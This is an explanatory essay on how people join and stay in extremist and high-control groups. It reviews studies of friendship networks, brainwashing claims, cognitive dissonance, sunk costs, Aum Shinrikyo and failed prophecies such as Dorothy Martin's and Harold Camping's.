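Even a real difference in risk could have several causes. People choose friends who resemble them, so an angry young man may seek out radical company because he is already half convinced. Secret organizations also need members they can trust, and one that vets applicants through friends and relatives will have many members who are friends or relatives, whatever persuaded them of the cause. Sageman told Marlena Telvick, for her article *Al Qaeda Today*, that al-Qaeda invited only 15 to 25 percent of the people who went through its camps to become members.

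The sociologist David Smilde addressed part of this problem by interviewing men in Caracas who had become evangelical Christians and men who had not. Living with an evangelical made conversion more likely, especially for men who no longer lived with the family they grew up in. This supports the idea that close ties matter and that other ties can counteract them. Smilde also stressed that people have some say in whom they live with and listen to, so a man's ties can partly reflect a choice he has already begun to make. But evangelical churches are legal and respectable, and nobody has made an equally good comparison for terrorists.

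### Testing the brainwashing account

Some psychologists and psychiatrists have offered a more alarming explanation of why people join high-control groups. On their account, the group's techniques overwhelm a recruit's judgement, and friendliness is one of the techniques. They generally follow Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who interviewed people who had been through "thought reform" in Communist China. In 1961 he listed eight features of an environment that can remake someone's beliefs:

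- **Milieu control:** leaders control what members hear and whom they talk to.
- **Mystical manipulation:** leaders stage events that seem spontaneous or providential.
- **Demand for purity:** members must strive for a perfection they cannot reach.
- **Confession:** members must reveal their faults and private thoughts.
- **Sacred science:** nobody may question the doctrine, which members regard as both holy and scientifically true.
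- **Loaded language:** stock phrases cut discussion short.
- **Doctrine over person:** when members' experience conflicts with the doctrine, they must distrust their experience.
- **Dispensing of existence:** the group decides who deserves to exist, and outsiders may not.

The psychologist Margaret Singer argued that some groups had perfected such persuasion. In *The process of brainwashing*, she describes a couple who had been loving parents before they joined a group in West Virginia. After a quarrel between toddlers, the group's leader ordered the couple to make their 23-month-old son apologize to her grandchild. The father beat the boy with a board for more than two and a half hours while the mother stayed in the room, and prosecutors blamed the beating for his death. The parents' fondness for other members does not easily explain this.

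Most sociologists rejected the brainwashing account. Richardson's *A critique of brainwashing claims* objects to applying ideas about prisoners of Communist governments to young people who joined new religions voluntarily. Barker's *Religious Movements* (1986) adds that supporters of the account had rarely studied current members. These supporters relied heavily on former members who had been through "deprogramming", in which someone hired by the family held the member captive until he renounced his faith. Former members who had left on their own were much less hostile to their old groups.

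Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, tested the account by counting how many people resisted recruitment. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011), she describes following more than a thousand people who attended residential Unification Church workshops in the London area in 1979. Ninety percent did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. A review of her book in The Spectator (1984) put the share who were full-time members two years later at 4 percent. Barker concluded that the church's methods were neither irresistible nor irreversible. Anti-cult campaigners accused her of being an apologist for the church, but she had obtained independent funding and insisted on a membership list so she could choose whom to interview.

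Barker's figures refute the claim that a weekend with the Moonies could recruit anybody. Defenders of the brainwashing account reply that they never claimed this, and that 4 percent is a lot when joining means giving up a career to live as a missionary. The sociologist Stephen Kent argues that groups use brainwashing to keep members rather than to recruit them. Barker's figures are evidence against that version too, since most new members soon left, but they don't rule out strong effects on the few who stayed for decades.

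Much of the dispute is about the word "brainwashing". Lifton's list can accurately describe how some groups treat their members even if most visitors walk away. But that wouldn't mean that those who stay have lost the ability to judge, which parents had to believe to justify kidnapping them.

### What set the joiners apart?

Barker's study shows how many people joined but not how the joiners differed from the rest. *Psychological induction into the large-group* (Galanter, 1980), an American study of 104 workshop guests, comes closer to showing this. After the first two days, 71 percent of the guests dropped out. The 29 percent who continued through the 21-day programme already felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than the early dropouts did.

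Only 9 percent joined. They believed no more of the creed than the guests who dropped out late and felt no closer to the group, but they had weaker personal ties outside it. This fits Lofland and Stark's condition about outside ties and the story of the newly married student. It is also the best evidence that, among people who find a doctrine equally convincing, friends can determine who joins. The comparison is small, however, because 9 percent of 104 is about nine people.

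Researchers in Indonesia surveyed 137 terrorism detainees to try to establish whether group identity or ideology came first. They compared two possible chains leading from the need for significance to violent extremism. In one, the need strengthened people's identification with a group, which then strengthened their ideology. In the other, ideology came first. The group-first chain fitted the data better, but the detainees answered all the questions after they had joined, so the result cannot show the actual order of events.

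Ellenberg (2025), in *The Socio-Ideological Means Model of Radicalization*, tried to separate the influence of friends from that of ideas by experiment. In four of her eight studies, American participants read an argument for either voting in or boycotting the 2024 election, based on a political issue they cared about. They also read that a community of people who shared their concern favoured the opposite. She expected ambitious and intellectually confident people to follow the argument, and others to follow the community. None of her predictions held in any of the eight studies, which had 1,540 participants in total. A substantial minority said they would probably both vote and boycott.

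Ellenberg concluded that narratives and networks are inseparable in practice. In her view, people believe a story because others do, and believing it together makes them feel bound to each other. This is plausible for real movements, but her failed experiments are poor evidence for it. A sentence about an unnamed community is a weak substitute for a friend, and participants may have ignored it.

### People who radicalize alone

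Many people who seem to radicalize by reading alone at home have company online, so they may not be exceptions to the rule that friends come first. Sageman told Telvick in 2005 that five or six people in distant cities could become close friends in a chat room before they ever met, and that a bombing might follow within weeks of their decision to meet. He later claimed that from about 2004 the internet had replaced face-to-face contact as the place where jihadists influenced one another. *Jihad Dramatically Transformed?* tests this claim because police would have to move their resources if it were true.

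Ellenberg goes further and allows a network to be imaginary, or to consist of people from the past or future. A lone attacker who writes for admirers he has never met would then have a network. This has some merit, since such people often care how an audience will see them. But an imaginary friend cannot have come before the belief the way Daniel's classmate did, because the attacker must already have accepted some of the story to know whose admiration he wants.

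Personal contacts may influence what believers do more than what they believe. Researchers mapped the ties of 224 American extremists who had tried to join the Islamic State in Syria or Iraq, or had plotted attacks at home. Those with large, dense networks and trusted associates were more likely to try to travel abroad. Even those with few such contacts were committed enough to break the law, so extremism does not require a wide circle of fellow believers.

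### What the order of events shows

Friends are a common way into extremist and high-control groups, and strong outside ties can keep people out. It is less certain that belief usually comes after friendship, and in Galanter's study the two grew together. Even if belief does usually come later, converts may still have reasons for it. Lester had objections to the doctrine, but he told an observer that the missionary kept answering his questions and that he was beginning to "close the holes". He was reasoning about her answers, perhaps well, but he had already decided to follow her, and he had no close friend who might have raised the questions she left out.

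People also learn most of their true beliefs from someone they trust. A medical student accepts what her teachers say about the heart long before she can check it. But almost any other medical school would have taught her the same thing, because teachers base what they teach on evidence that does not depend on who befriended whom. Lofland and Stark thought the converts they studied could as easily have joined some other unusual religion. The group's advantage was that its members were there, befriended them and spent time with them. A belief that depends this much on who happened to be nearby could still be true, but the convert's confidence is poor evidence for it.

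The same reasoning applies to the agreement Daniel finds around him. He may be impressed that a dozen intelligent people have argued about the war for years and reached the same conclusion. But their views are not independent if each of them heard the case from the friend who brought them in, and those who were unconvinced drifted away. Their agreement may then be little better evidence than the opinion of whoever started the group.

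## How does a small commitment grow into a total one?

The discussion group has cost Daniel some evenings and a few old friendships. Violent movements eventually ask for far more than that, though seldom at the start. Four mechanisms could take someone from the evenings to the violence, and they make different predictions:

- People feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with something they have done, and they may relieve it by changing a belief. Psychologists call this cognitive dissonance. It predicts that belief follows action, especially when people had little outside reason to act.
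- In sunk-cost escalation, people keep investing in a failing course because of what they have already put in. A newcomer with nothing invested would look at the same prospects and stop.
- With graded requests, a group asks each time for only slightly more than before. Members should then agree to things they would have refused on the first day.
- Commitment can also destroy the alternatives to it. Members who have lost their exit options may stay after they stop believing, and should leave if somebody offers them a way out.

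### Saying it and then believing it

The psychologist Leon Festinger published his theory of dissonance in 1957, soon after studying a flying-saucer group whose prophecy had failed. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) reports the best-known test of the theory. Seventy-one male students at Stanford each spent half an hour loading spools onto a tray and another half-hour turning pegs. The experimenter then told some of them that his assistant had not turned up, and offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next student that the tasks had been fun. Afterwards, an interviewer who seemed unconnected to the experiment asked everyone how enjoyable the tasks had been.

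Students rated the tasks on a scale from −5 to +5. Those who had told no lie gave an average rating of −0.45, and those who had lied for $20 gave −0.05. Those who had lied for $1 gave +1.35, so the smaller payment had produced the larger change of opinion.

Festinger and Carlsmith explain this by proposing that dissonance depends on the ratio D ÷ (D + C), where D is the total weight of the thoughts that conflict with what someone said and C is the total weight of those that support it. Suppose "I was bored" has a weight of 4. If $1 has a weight of 1 as a reason for lying, the ratio is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. If $20 has a weight of 12, it is 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25. A student paid $20 knows why he lied, so he can go on thinking the tasks were dull. If this is right, a movement that bribes or threatens people will get their obedience, while one that merely asks may change their minds.

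The experiment was small. Festinger and Carlsmith discarded the data of 11 students, which left 20 in each group. Seven of the 11 came from the $1 group, including two who had admitted to the waiting student that the tasks were boring. People who refuse to tell a lie may also be the least likely to come to believe it, so leaving them out could have exaggerated the result.

### The 2024 replication

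Later researchers mostly varied people's freedom to refuse instead of their pay. They asked students to write in favour of something they opposed, and reminded only some that they could say no. Those who felt free to refuse should have had less excuse for what they wrote, and so should have changed their minds more.

In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran this design in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The main analysis included 3,822 of the 4,898 participants they recruited. In most laboratories, the unwelcome policy was a rise in tuition fees. One group wrote arguments for the policy after being reminded that they could refuse, a second group was told to write them, and a third wrote about other policies.

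People who received the reminder felt much freer to decline, but it made no difference to their opinions. On a nine-point scale of support for the policy, the free group averaged 2.60 and the instructed group 2.66, while people who had written about something else averaged 2.14. Arguing for the policy had therefore raised support by about half a point, but both groups still firmly opposed it.

Dissonance may not explain even that half-point. People who spend five minutes thinking of reasons for a fee rise may simply persuade themselves. Vaidis and colleagues found that arguing against one's own view felt uncomfortable, as dissonance theory predicts. But the people who felt most uncomfortable ended up least favourable to the policy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that discomfort drives the change.

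Defenders of the theory think the experiment never created a proper comparison. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), by the psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, points out that even the instructed students felt moderately free, so they too should have changed their minds. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data and found that writing against one's own view shifted opinions only among people who said they had felt free. The Harmon-Joneses also question the choice to repeat a 1983 study that produced the effect in only one of its two experiments. Here they partly concede the critics' point, because they admit that the effect is hard to produce.

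The replication team replied in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) that students who hate the idea of higher fees may feel less free while arguing for them and also be less likely to change their minds, which would produce the pattern in the reanalysis without any dissonance. Nine earlier studies had reported even more freedom among their instructed participants and had still claimed support for the theory. The team also checked 104 earlier experiments of this type. These averaged about 17 people per condition, and none reached the roughly 86 needed to detect an effect of the size usual in social psychology.

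The reply does not refute dissonance theory, and Sleegers and his co-authors do not say it does. But the effect is too small and unreliable to explain how someone gets from a discussion group to murder. Real sacrifices might change people more than writing a short essay does, but the preprint *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* reports that military conscription does not make people justify their service and that harsher hazing does not make American fraternities more united. Conscription is a poor test, because men who had no choice already have an excuse for what they did. Hazing is a better test, because students volunteer for it.

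### Throwing good money after bad

In 1976 Barry Staw, who studied decisions in organizations, asked 240 business students to play a company's finance chief. Half chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research, and the other half learned that a predecessor had chosen. Everyone then read that the chosen division had since done well or badly, and split another $20 million between the two divisions. Students whose own choice had failed gave that division about $13 million. The other groups gave the chosen division between $8 million and $9.5 million.

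The company had lost the same money no matter who made the first decision, so students who cared only about the loss should have behaved alike. Staw concluded that people were trying to justify themselves. If he was right, a movement's founders should find it harder to change course than the people who inherit it.

Dustin Sleesman and colleagues' 2012 meta-analysis of more than 160 studies found strong evidence that people invest more after spending money or time. Attempts to repeat Staw's own experiment have been less successful. FORRT's online record of them, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists one failure and one mixed result. The failure is *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021), in which 365 participants simply put more money into the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating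 Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw.

Some people hold on to a bad option after working for it. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people earn a lottery ticket by doing a task, then offered to swap it for a plainly better one. Twenty-three percent kept the worse ticket. The general tendency to overvalue what one owns explained only about a third of this effect. It is less clear that mental effort has the same effect as money. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) note that several direct attempts to repeat one finding of this kind failed. This matters here because much of what Daniel has invested is study.

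Sticking with a bad investment can also improve a person's reputation. In experiments with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that observers rated people who persisted after an earlier investment as more competent and warmer than people who quit. When there was no earlier investment, observers rated the people who quit higher on both traits. A group member who wants his companions' respect therefore has a reason to persist even if he can see that his investment is lost.

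### Small requests and lost exits

In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawns. Seventeen percent agreed, compared with 76 percent of those whom a researcher had earlier asked to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Few later experiments found nearly as large an effect. A 1983 review by Arthur Beaman and colleagues found that the average effect was small, and that nearly half the studies had found no effect or the opposite one.

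Laboratory studies may understate what a group can do by making requests over months. A movement can watch who hesitates over a small favour and stop asking that person for more. The people who eventually face a serious demand have agreed to every earlier request, partly because those requests changed them and partly because the group stopped asking everyone else.

Losing the alternatives to staying in a group is different from both this and sunk-cost escalation. Money that a member gave away last year is gone whether she stays or leaves, so it should not affect her decision, but the job she could return to should. Suppose life in the group is worth 6 to her even if its doctrine is false. Life outside was worth 10 when she joined, but she has since lost touch with her friends and let her professional licence lapse, and it is now worth 3. She would then be right to stay even if she were certain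 that the doctrine is false.

Someone in this position may look like a fanatic to outsiders, because she attends every meeting and says what the others say. Arguments against the doctrine will not get her out, since she already accepts them, but a place to live and a job might. But many of the Unification Church recruits Barker studied left early, which suggests that losing outside options does not keep everyone in.

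### Why strict groups demand sacrifice

In the early 1990s the economist Laurence Iannaccone argued that strange clothes, forbidden foods and bans on outside friends help a group by driving away free riders, who enjoy the company but do little of the work. A congregation or commune depends on its members' enthusiasm, and free riders dilute it.

The screening works only if the rules hurt the half-hearted more than the devoted. Suppose each member's benefit equals the average number of hours members put in each week. Half put in ten hours and half put in two, so everyone gets a benefit of 6. The group then bans outside friendships. The devoted have few of these and lose 2, while the half-hearted would lose 11. The half-hearted leave, because even the highest possible benefit, 10, would not make up for that loss. The average rises to ten hours, and the devoted end up with 10 − 2 = 8, which is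 more than the 6 they had before, even though the ban gives them nothing directly.

The anthropologist Richard Sosis tested the idea on American communes, most of them from the nineteenth century. In a sample of 200, about 39 percent of the religious communes still existed after twenty years, compared with 6 percent of the secular ones. In 2003 Sosis and Eric Bressler counted the sacrifices that 83 communes had required, such as giving up alcohol, meat or private property. Religious communes lasted longer when they required more sacrifices, but the number made no detectable difference in secular communes.

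Screening alone does not explain that contrast, since giving up meat should put off a half-hearted socialist as much as a half-hearted Christian. Sosis suspects that a rule lasts better when members consider it sacred and don't ask what it is for. Survival could also be partly the cause of the rules, since a commune that lasts fifty years has more time to add them.

Iannaccone's account and dissonance theory explain differently why people who have sacrificed a lot tend to believe a lot. Dissonance theory holds that the sacrifice strengthened their belief. If Iannaccone is right, the sacrifice may have changed nobody's mind, and those who believed less left. In both cases a member sees only devoted people around her, which makes her own doubts seem stranger than they are.

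### One member, five stages

Clara is a fictional bookkeeper who joins a group that promises to prepare people for the collapse of society. The table shows what she gives up at each stage and what she would lose by deciding she had been wrong.

| What she gives | What moves her along | What admitting error would cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Time.** One evening a week becomes three, then most weekends. | Graded requests: each addition is small next to what she already does. | Some embarrassment and a few lost months. |
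| **Her job.** She resigns to keep the group's accounts without pay. | Dissonance: nobody paid or forced her, so she explains the choice to herself by deciding the work is vital. | Admitting that she gave up a career for nothing, though she could still find another post. |
| **Her savings.** She pays for half a shelter, then borrows to finish it. | Sunk-cost escalation: if she stops, the first payment was a waste. | Debt, and no money for rent elsewhere. |
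| **Her family.** She moves in with the group and stops answering her parents' calls. | Lost exits: everyone who might take her in is now a member or a stranger. | Losing all her friends at once and asking for help from people she has hurt. |
| **Illegal acts.** She falsifies records, then helps to lock up a man who wants to leave. | Lost exits again: the police are now a danger to her. | Prison, and the knowledge that she harmed an innocent man. |

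The entry for her job is the least certain, since it relies on the effect of free choice that the 2024 replication failed to find. The right-hand column does not depend on that effect. The evidence that society will collapse may be as weak in the fifth stage as in the first, but Clara now has far more to lose by looking at it honestly. A friend could have talked her out of the belief over coffee in the first month, but agreeing with that friend now would mean accepting that she is a criminal.

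### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, began in 1984 as a small yoga class. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, promised enlightenment through ascetic training. Followers could attend classes and keep their jobs, but the most committed became renunciates, who moved into the group's buildings, handed over their property and cut ties with their families.

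The first death was an accident. In September 1988 a follower named Terayuki Majima became agitated during training and died after others held him in cold water. Aum was seeking legal recognition as a religious organization, so the leaders burned the body and told nobody. Shuji Taguchi, a member who knew about the death, then wanted to leave. In February 1989 senior followers strangled him on Asahara's orders. That November they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was helping members' families, along with his wife and baby son. In 1994 Aum killed eight people by releasing sarin in Matsumoto, where judges were hearing a land dispute against it.

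Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religion, treats Aum Shinrikyo's concealment of Majima's death as a turning point. The group's escalation resembles a series of graded requests, since hardly anyone in the original yoga class would have agreed to gas commuters. But the group also had a practical reason for its early murders, because a defector could ruin it by exposing the cover-up. After Taguchi's murder, a defector could also get its leaders hanged, and any follower who knew about the murder knew what might happen to people who tried to leave.

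Asahara justified killing with a doctrine he called *poa*, which held that a spiritually advanced person could kill someone to send the soul to a better rebirth. He had told followers in 1987, before the deaths, that a disciple might rightly kill on a guru's orders, so the killers did not invent the belief afterward to excuse themselves. Dissonance may still have made the idea more attractive to those involved once people had died.

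Complicity in a crime could tie someone to Aum even without belief. In January 1994 a former member named Kotaro Ochida broke into an Aum building with Hideaki Yasuda to rescue Yasuda's mother, who was a patient there. Guards caught them, and Asahara told Yasuda that he could go home only if he killed Ochida. Yasuda strangled him, which gave Yasuda his own reason to avoid the police. Complicity could also give a member leverage over Asahara. Kazuaki Okazaki, who had helped to kill the Sakamoto family, ran away in 1990 and made Asahara pay him to keep quiet.

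Small steps explain the followers better than they explain Asahara. Robert Jay Lifton, who drew up the list of thought-reform techniques, puts more weight on Asahara's vision of a world that had to be destroyed before it could be saved. Aum tried to make biological weapons in 1990, soon after its candidates lost badly in a parliamentary election, and it did not need weapons on that scale to hide a few murders. Most members did not go down the same path either. Aum had roughly 10,000 followers in Japan, more than a thousand of them renunciates, and most knew nothing of the killings until the police arrived.

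## Do believers hold on when a prophecy fails?

Clara's group expects society to collapse but names no date, so its members can always wait a little longer. Some groups name a date. When it passes, their members learn a plain fact that contradicts what they believed, and if better information corrects people, it should correct them then. Largely because of one book about a small group near Chicago, social scientists long thought that a failed prophecy often strengthens believers' faith instead.

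### The flood of December 1954

In 1956, the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter published *When Prophecy Fails*, a book about Dorothy Martin, a housewife who believed that beings from space wrote messages through her hand. According to these messages, a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and flying saucers would collect her followers the evening before. Her chief followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, posing as believers.

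On the last evening the group waited at Martin's house. They had learned a password and removed all metal from their clothes. Martin sent them out to the yard several times, but no saucer came. Before dawn she wrote down a new message: the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Festinger and his colleagues reported that members who had been turning reporters away began calling newspapers themselves. The researchers explained the calls as a way to reduce dissonance, since a belief seems more likely to be true when more people share it.

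They did not expect every disappointed believer to start preaching. They set five conditions:

1. The believer holds the belief with deep conviction, and it affects how he behaves.
2. He has taken steps for its sake that are hard to undo.
3. The belief is specific enough for events to refute it.
4. Events do refute it, and he recognizes this.
5. He has the support of other believers afterwards.

The first two conditions make the belief hard to give up, while the next two put pressure on believers to abandon it. Whether they keep it depends on whether they have other believers around them, so we should expect someone who faces the disappointment alone to lose faith.

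The book became famous at once. It offered an explanation of how the Seventh-day Adventists and Jehovah's Witnesses had survived failed prophecies, according to Religion News Service's *When Trumpian prophecy fails* (2020). Some New Testament scholars applied it to the first Christians, whose leader had been executed. The book also told a good story, and Alison Lurie based a novel on it.

### What the researchers' own notes show

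In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Thomas Kelly (2025) compares the book with 1950s UFO magazines and a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan. He concludes that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. His evidence is stronger for some parts of this conclusion than for others.

His claim about the preaching is well supported. Festinger and his colleagues described a short burst of publicity in August and September 1954, followed by secrecy. But Martin had already received messages in April and May telling her to "spread the news", and others assigned Lillian Laughead to send copies to every flying-saucer club she could reach. Festinger's team also wrote that apparently none of the fifty or more people who received Charles Laughead's first letter about the flood published it, but the magazine *Roundhouse* printed it in September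 and a sequel in October. Martin also sought converts among local high-school students, and parents' groups objected.

So the group did preach before the date, though nobody counted how much. Some of the most vivid examples come from the final days. On December 18 Riecken noted "a great deal of proselytizing", but the saucers had already failed to arrive once by then, so Festinger could treat the preaching as a response to that. Kelly objects that Festinger and his colleagues moved the starting point to suit their theory. They classed it as minimal preaching when Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a cemetery salesman in early December, but called it a good illustration of her technique when she did much the same with an air force sergeant on December 18. Any increase consisted mostly of a few days of talking to the press. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting.

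The most damaging papers are the researchers' accounts of their own conduct. Martin introduced Riecken to the others as "Brother Henry", a title she gave nobody else, and no one was to contradict him. In early December Riecken wrote that he could have taken over the movement if he had brought it any kind of message. When the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up just about everything and "can't afford to doubt". Riecken then went back inside and announced that his own doubts were gone. Martin brightened, started writing, and produced the message about the light.

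Other observers also gave the group reasons to believe. Elizabeth Williams told the Laugheads that she dreamed a luminous man rescued her from a flood, and Martin took her arrival as independent confirmation. After the date passed, Riecken claimed to be the "earthly verifier", whose task was to check the members' accounts. This got him interviews and sealed documents.

This conduct spoils the study whatever happened to the members' beliefs. The fifth condition is the support of other believers, and the researchers were providing some of it. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, they and their paid observers made up a third of the group. Nobody can know whether Martin would have written the message if Riecken had not been there. Laughead's speech is still some evidence. Riecken prompted it, but Laughead really had lost his job for promoting the prophecy, and he came up with his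 own reason for not doubting, the same one Clara would have by her fifth stage.

Kelly's claim that Martin recanted is weaker. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Both dropped the original prediction without admitting a mistake, and Martin's remark is hard to reconcile with her sending people into the yard to meet a saucer. Within two years she was telling an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. She later taught as Sister Thedra, and she didn't defend the prophecy, or the message that explained away its failure, in any of the 24 volumes of her teachings. This shows that she stopped promoting them, but not what she thought in private. There is no record that the Laugheads recanted.

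Everyone agrees that the group broke up within weeks, which had already made a writer for Discover doubt the book's conclusion. They disagree about why it broke up. Festinger and his colleagues blamed the authorities, who were threatening Martin with a mental hospital and the Laugheads with the loss of their children. The notes support both this explanation and plain disappointment. Martin fled her house to avoid the police, and at the hideout a young follower said that the younger people "felt let down". Most members are known only by pseudonyms, so their later beliefs are largely guesswork.

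The charge of deliberate misrepresentation rests partly on a box of sealed prophecies. The book illustrates the lasting faith of a believer called Mark by saying that he had the box and would not open it, even to get his own papers back. According to the notes, Riecken sealed the box himself and gave it to a paid observer. Festinger's numbers also changed. In 1956 he and his colleagues described 33 people who attended meetings in Michigan, of whom eight were heavily committed. A year later he wrote that Martin's group had 25 to 30 members who "believed completely". Bad memory is a weak explanation for these discrepancies, because the researchers had their notes in front of them.

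### Can the theory do without the case?

The Harmon-Joneses, who also defended dissonance theory against the 2024 replication, reply that the theory rests on later experiments. They add that Festinger never predicted that belief would always grow stronger after a refutation, or that the effect would last forever. They cite a 1975 study in which Christians read an article denying that Jesus was the son of God. Those who accepted the article as true then expressed a stronger belief in his divinity.

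They are right that the theory could be true even if Festinger had invented Martin. But reading an article is a far smaller hardship than losing a career, and the readers who accepted the article may already have differed from the rest. The book was also the main evidence for the theory's most striking prediction, that refutation turns believers into missionaries. Researchers who looked for this in other groups mostly failed to find it. In *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, forty years before the files were unsealed, Melton (1985) advised scholars to discard the idea and pointed out that Martin's group had also sought press attention before the predicted flood.

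*Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) argues that scholars have wrongly reduced Festinger's theory to the claim about preaching. But the broader version excludes very little. A believer can reduce dissonance by preaching, reinterpreting the prophecy or giving up the belief, so all three outcomes fit the theory unless it specifies in advance which to expect. The five conditions were meant to specify this.

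Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed, and that Kelly should have paid more attention to this. Kelly does not count that commitment because Festinger and his colleagues never thought that a failed date should make a Christian sect give up Christianity. By that standard, only belief in the flood matters, which is a fair way to test the book. But Gulyas's point is more important for understanding whether facts correct a fanatic, since Martin gave up one prediction and kept trusting the source that had supplied it.

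One contributor to *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thinks Kelly's critique is self-defeating, because if the psychologists responded to contrary events by vigorously spreading their theory, they behaved just as they said believers do. The parallel holds only if the psychologists still believed the theory. If they knew their account was false, they were lying, and people can lie without any dissonance to relieve.

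### Five dollars now or more after the end

A group's reaction to a failed prophecy is weak evidence of how people handle refutation unless its members believed the prophecy beforehand. Members might repeat a prediction out of loyalty while quietly making plans for the month after the predicted date, and they would then have little to explain when it failed.

Harold Camping ran Family Radio, an evangelical network. He predicted that the rapture, when God takes the saved up to heaven, would come on May 21, 2011, and that the world would end on October 21, according to Religioscope's *Apocalypticism experiment finds believers forego economic incentives in their end times beliefs* (2013). In *The economics of faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) offered his followers a choice between $5 at once, before May 21, and a larger amount, up to $500, four weeks later, after that date. They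 made the same offers to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but set no date.

Let p be the probability that a follower gives to the rapture on May 21, and suppose that money after it is worthless to her. Let d be the value she puts on a dollar in four weeks compared with a dollar today, and L the later payment. She should take the $5 if

5 > (1 − p) × d × L

If d is 0.9, someone who thinks the prediction is nonsense will wait for anything above $5.56, while someone who gives it a 90 percent chance will wait only for about $56 or more. A person who turns down $500 must put the chance at about 99 percent or more.

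Nearly all of Camping's followers turned down the $500. The Adventists were generally willing to wait for a modest increase, so the followers' choices do not simply reflect impatience or doubt that the economists would pay.

Augenblick and colleagues treat faith as something people can want for its own sake, as in Pascal's wager, where believing is worthwhile because of what God may give in return. A belief held for its benefits should weaken when it becomes expensive, but the followers' belief did not weaken at $500. Some followers may have refused the money to prove their loyalty to the economists, themselves or God. A follower who privately thought the odds were even would have given up an expected $225 by refusing. That is a lot for a gesture, although some followers had already spent their savings on the cause. The sample was also only a couple of dozen followers. Even so, their choices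 are better evidence of sincerity than anything they could have said in an interview, and they could not revise those choices in hindsight.

When May 21 passed quietly, Camping announced that a spiritual judgement had taken place that day and that the world would still end in October. After October he gave up, and in March 2012 he wrote that setting a date had been sinful. Family Radio, which the prophecy had made famous, lost money and sold some of its largest stations, but it stayed on the air. In 2018 it stopped broadcasting his teachings.

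### How a movement gets past its date

Camping's first response was a standard one. Melton argues that members rarely experience a failed prophecy as a failure, because they decide that the event took place invisibly, which he calls "spiritualization". They also meet, pray and repair their confidence in one another, which he calls "reaffirmation".

His main example is the Millerites, followers of the American preacher William Miller. About 50,000 people expected Christ to return by October 22, 1844. One group waited in Hiram Edson's barn in Port Gibson, New York. At dawn some of them went home, and Edson led the others in prayer. Later, on his way to comfort other believers, Edson concluded that they had misunderstood what would happen that day. Christ had been due to enter the innermost room of the heavenly temple, not to leave the temple. The believers who accepted this became the Seventh-day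 Adventists. Miller himself confessed his error.

Festinger and his colleagues wrote that Miller's movement had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845. Melton objects that there are several million Millerites today, but he overstates his case when he says that most Millerites accepted Edson's view. The Adventists had about 3,500 members when they organized as a church in 1863, which is 7 percent of Miller's following even if none of them were new converts. The present church could have grown from that small group.

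Some movements learn to avoid setting dates for their prophecies. In 1814, the English prophet Joanna Southcott announced at 64 that she would give birth to a holy child named Shiloh. She died without having a baby. Her follower George Turner declared that God had taken the child from her womb to heaven, and most believers stayed. Turner then predicted that Shiloh would return in 1820. When this failed too, he lost his influence to a rival, John Wroe, who gave no date.

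Several dates prophesied by Jehovah's Witnesses have passed without the expected events. Their publications raised high expectations for 1975, and some Witnesses sold their homes to preach full time. By the organization's own figures, the number of active Witnesses fell by a few percent in the late 1970s and then grew again. Kelly cites two studies, one of them on Dutch Witnesses after 1975, which found that failed dates reduced or harmed their preaching. *How Prophecy Succeeds* attributes the changing dates mostly to revised biblical chronology and argues that Witnesses use prophecy more to discern God's plan than to predict events. That may well describe how they see prophecy now, but those who sold their homes before 1975 had taken it as a prediction.

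QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, had no church to hold it together. Its followers believed that Donald Trump would have a secret ring of child abusers arrested, and many expected this before Joe Biden's inauguration on January 20, 2021. When Biden took office, some followers publicly gave up their belief, and others moved the date to March 4. In polls by the Public Religion Research Institute, 14 percent of Americans accepted QAnon's core beliefs in 2021 and 23 percent did in 2023. The questions did not mention a date, and careless answers inflate such figures, so the rise does not show that the disappointed believers held on. But the failure does not appear to have ended belief in QAnon's ideas. The first prediction by "Q", in October 2017, was that the police would arrest Hillary Clinton within days, and almost all of the movement's growth came after that prediction failed.

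### How often do groups survive?

Until recently, most scholars of new religions thought that groups normally survive a failed prophecy. Melton held that times of testing "tend to strengthen, not destroy" religious groups. In 1999 the sociologist Lorne Dawson concluded that many groups survive, but he doubted that they preach more afterward. Kelly's companion survey, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), finds that the most common outcome in the published cases is the end of the group.

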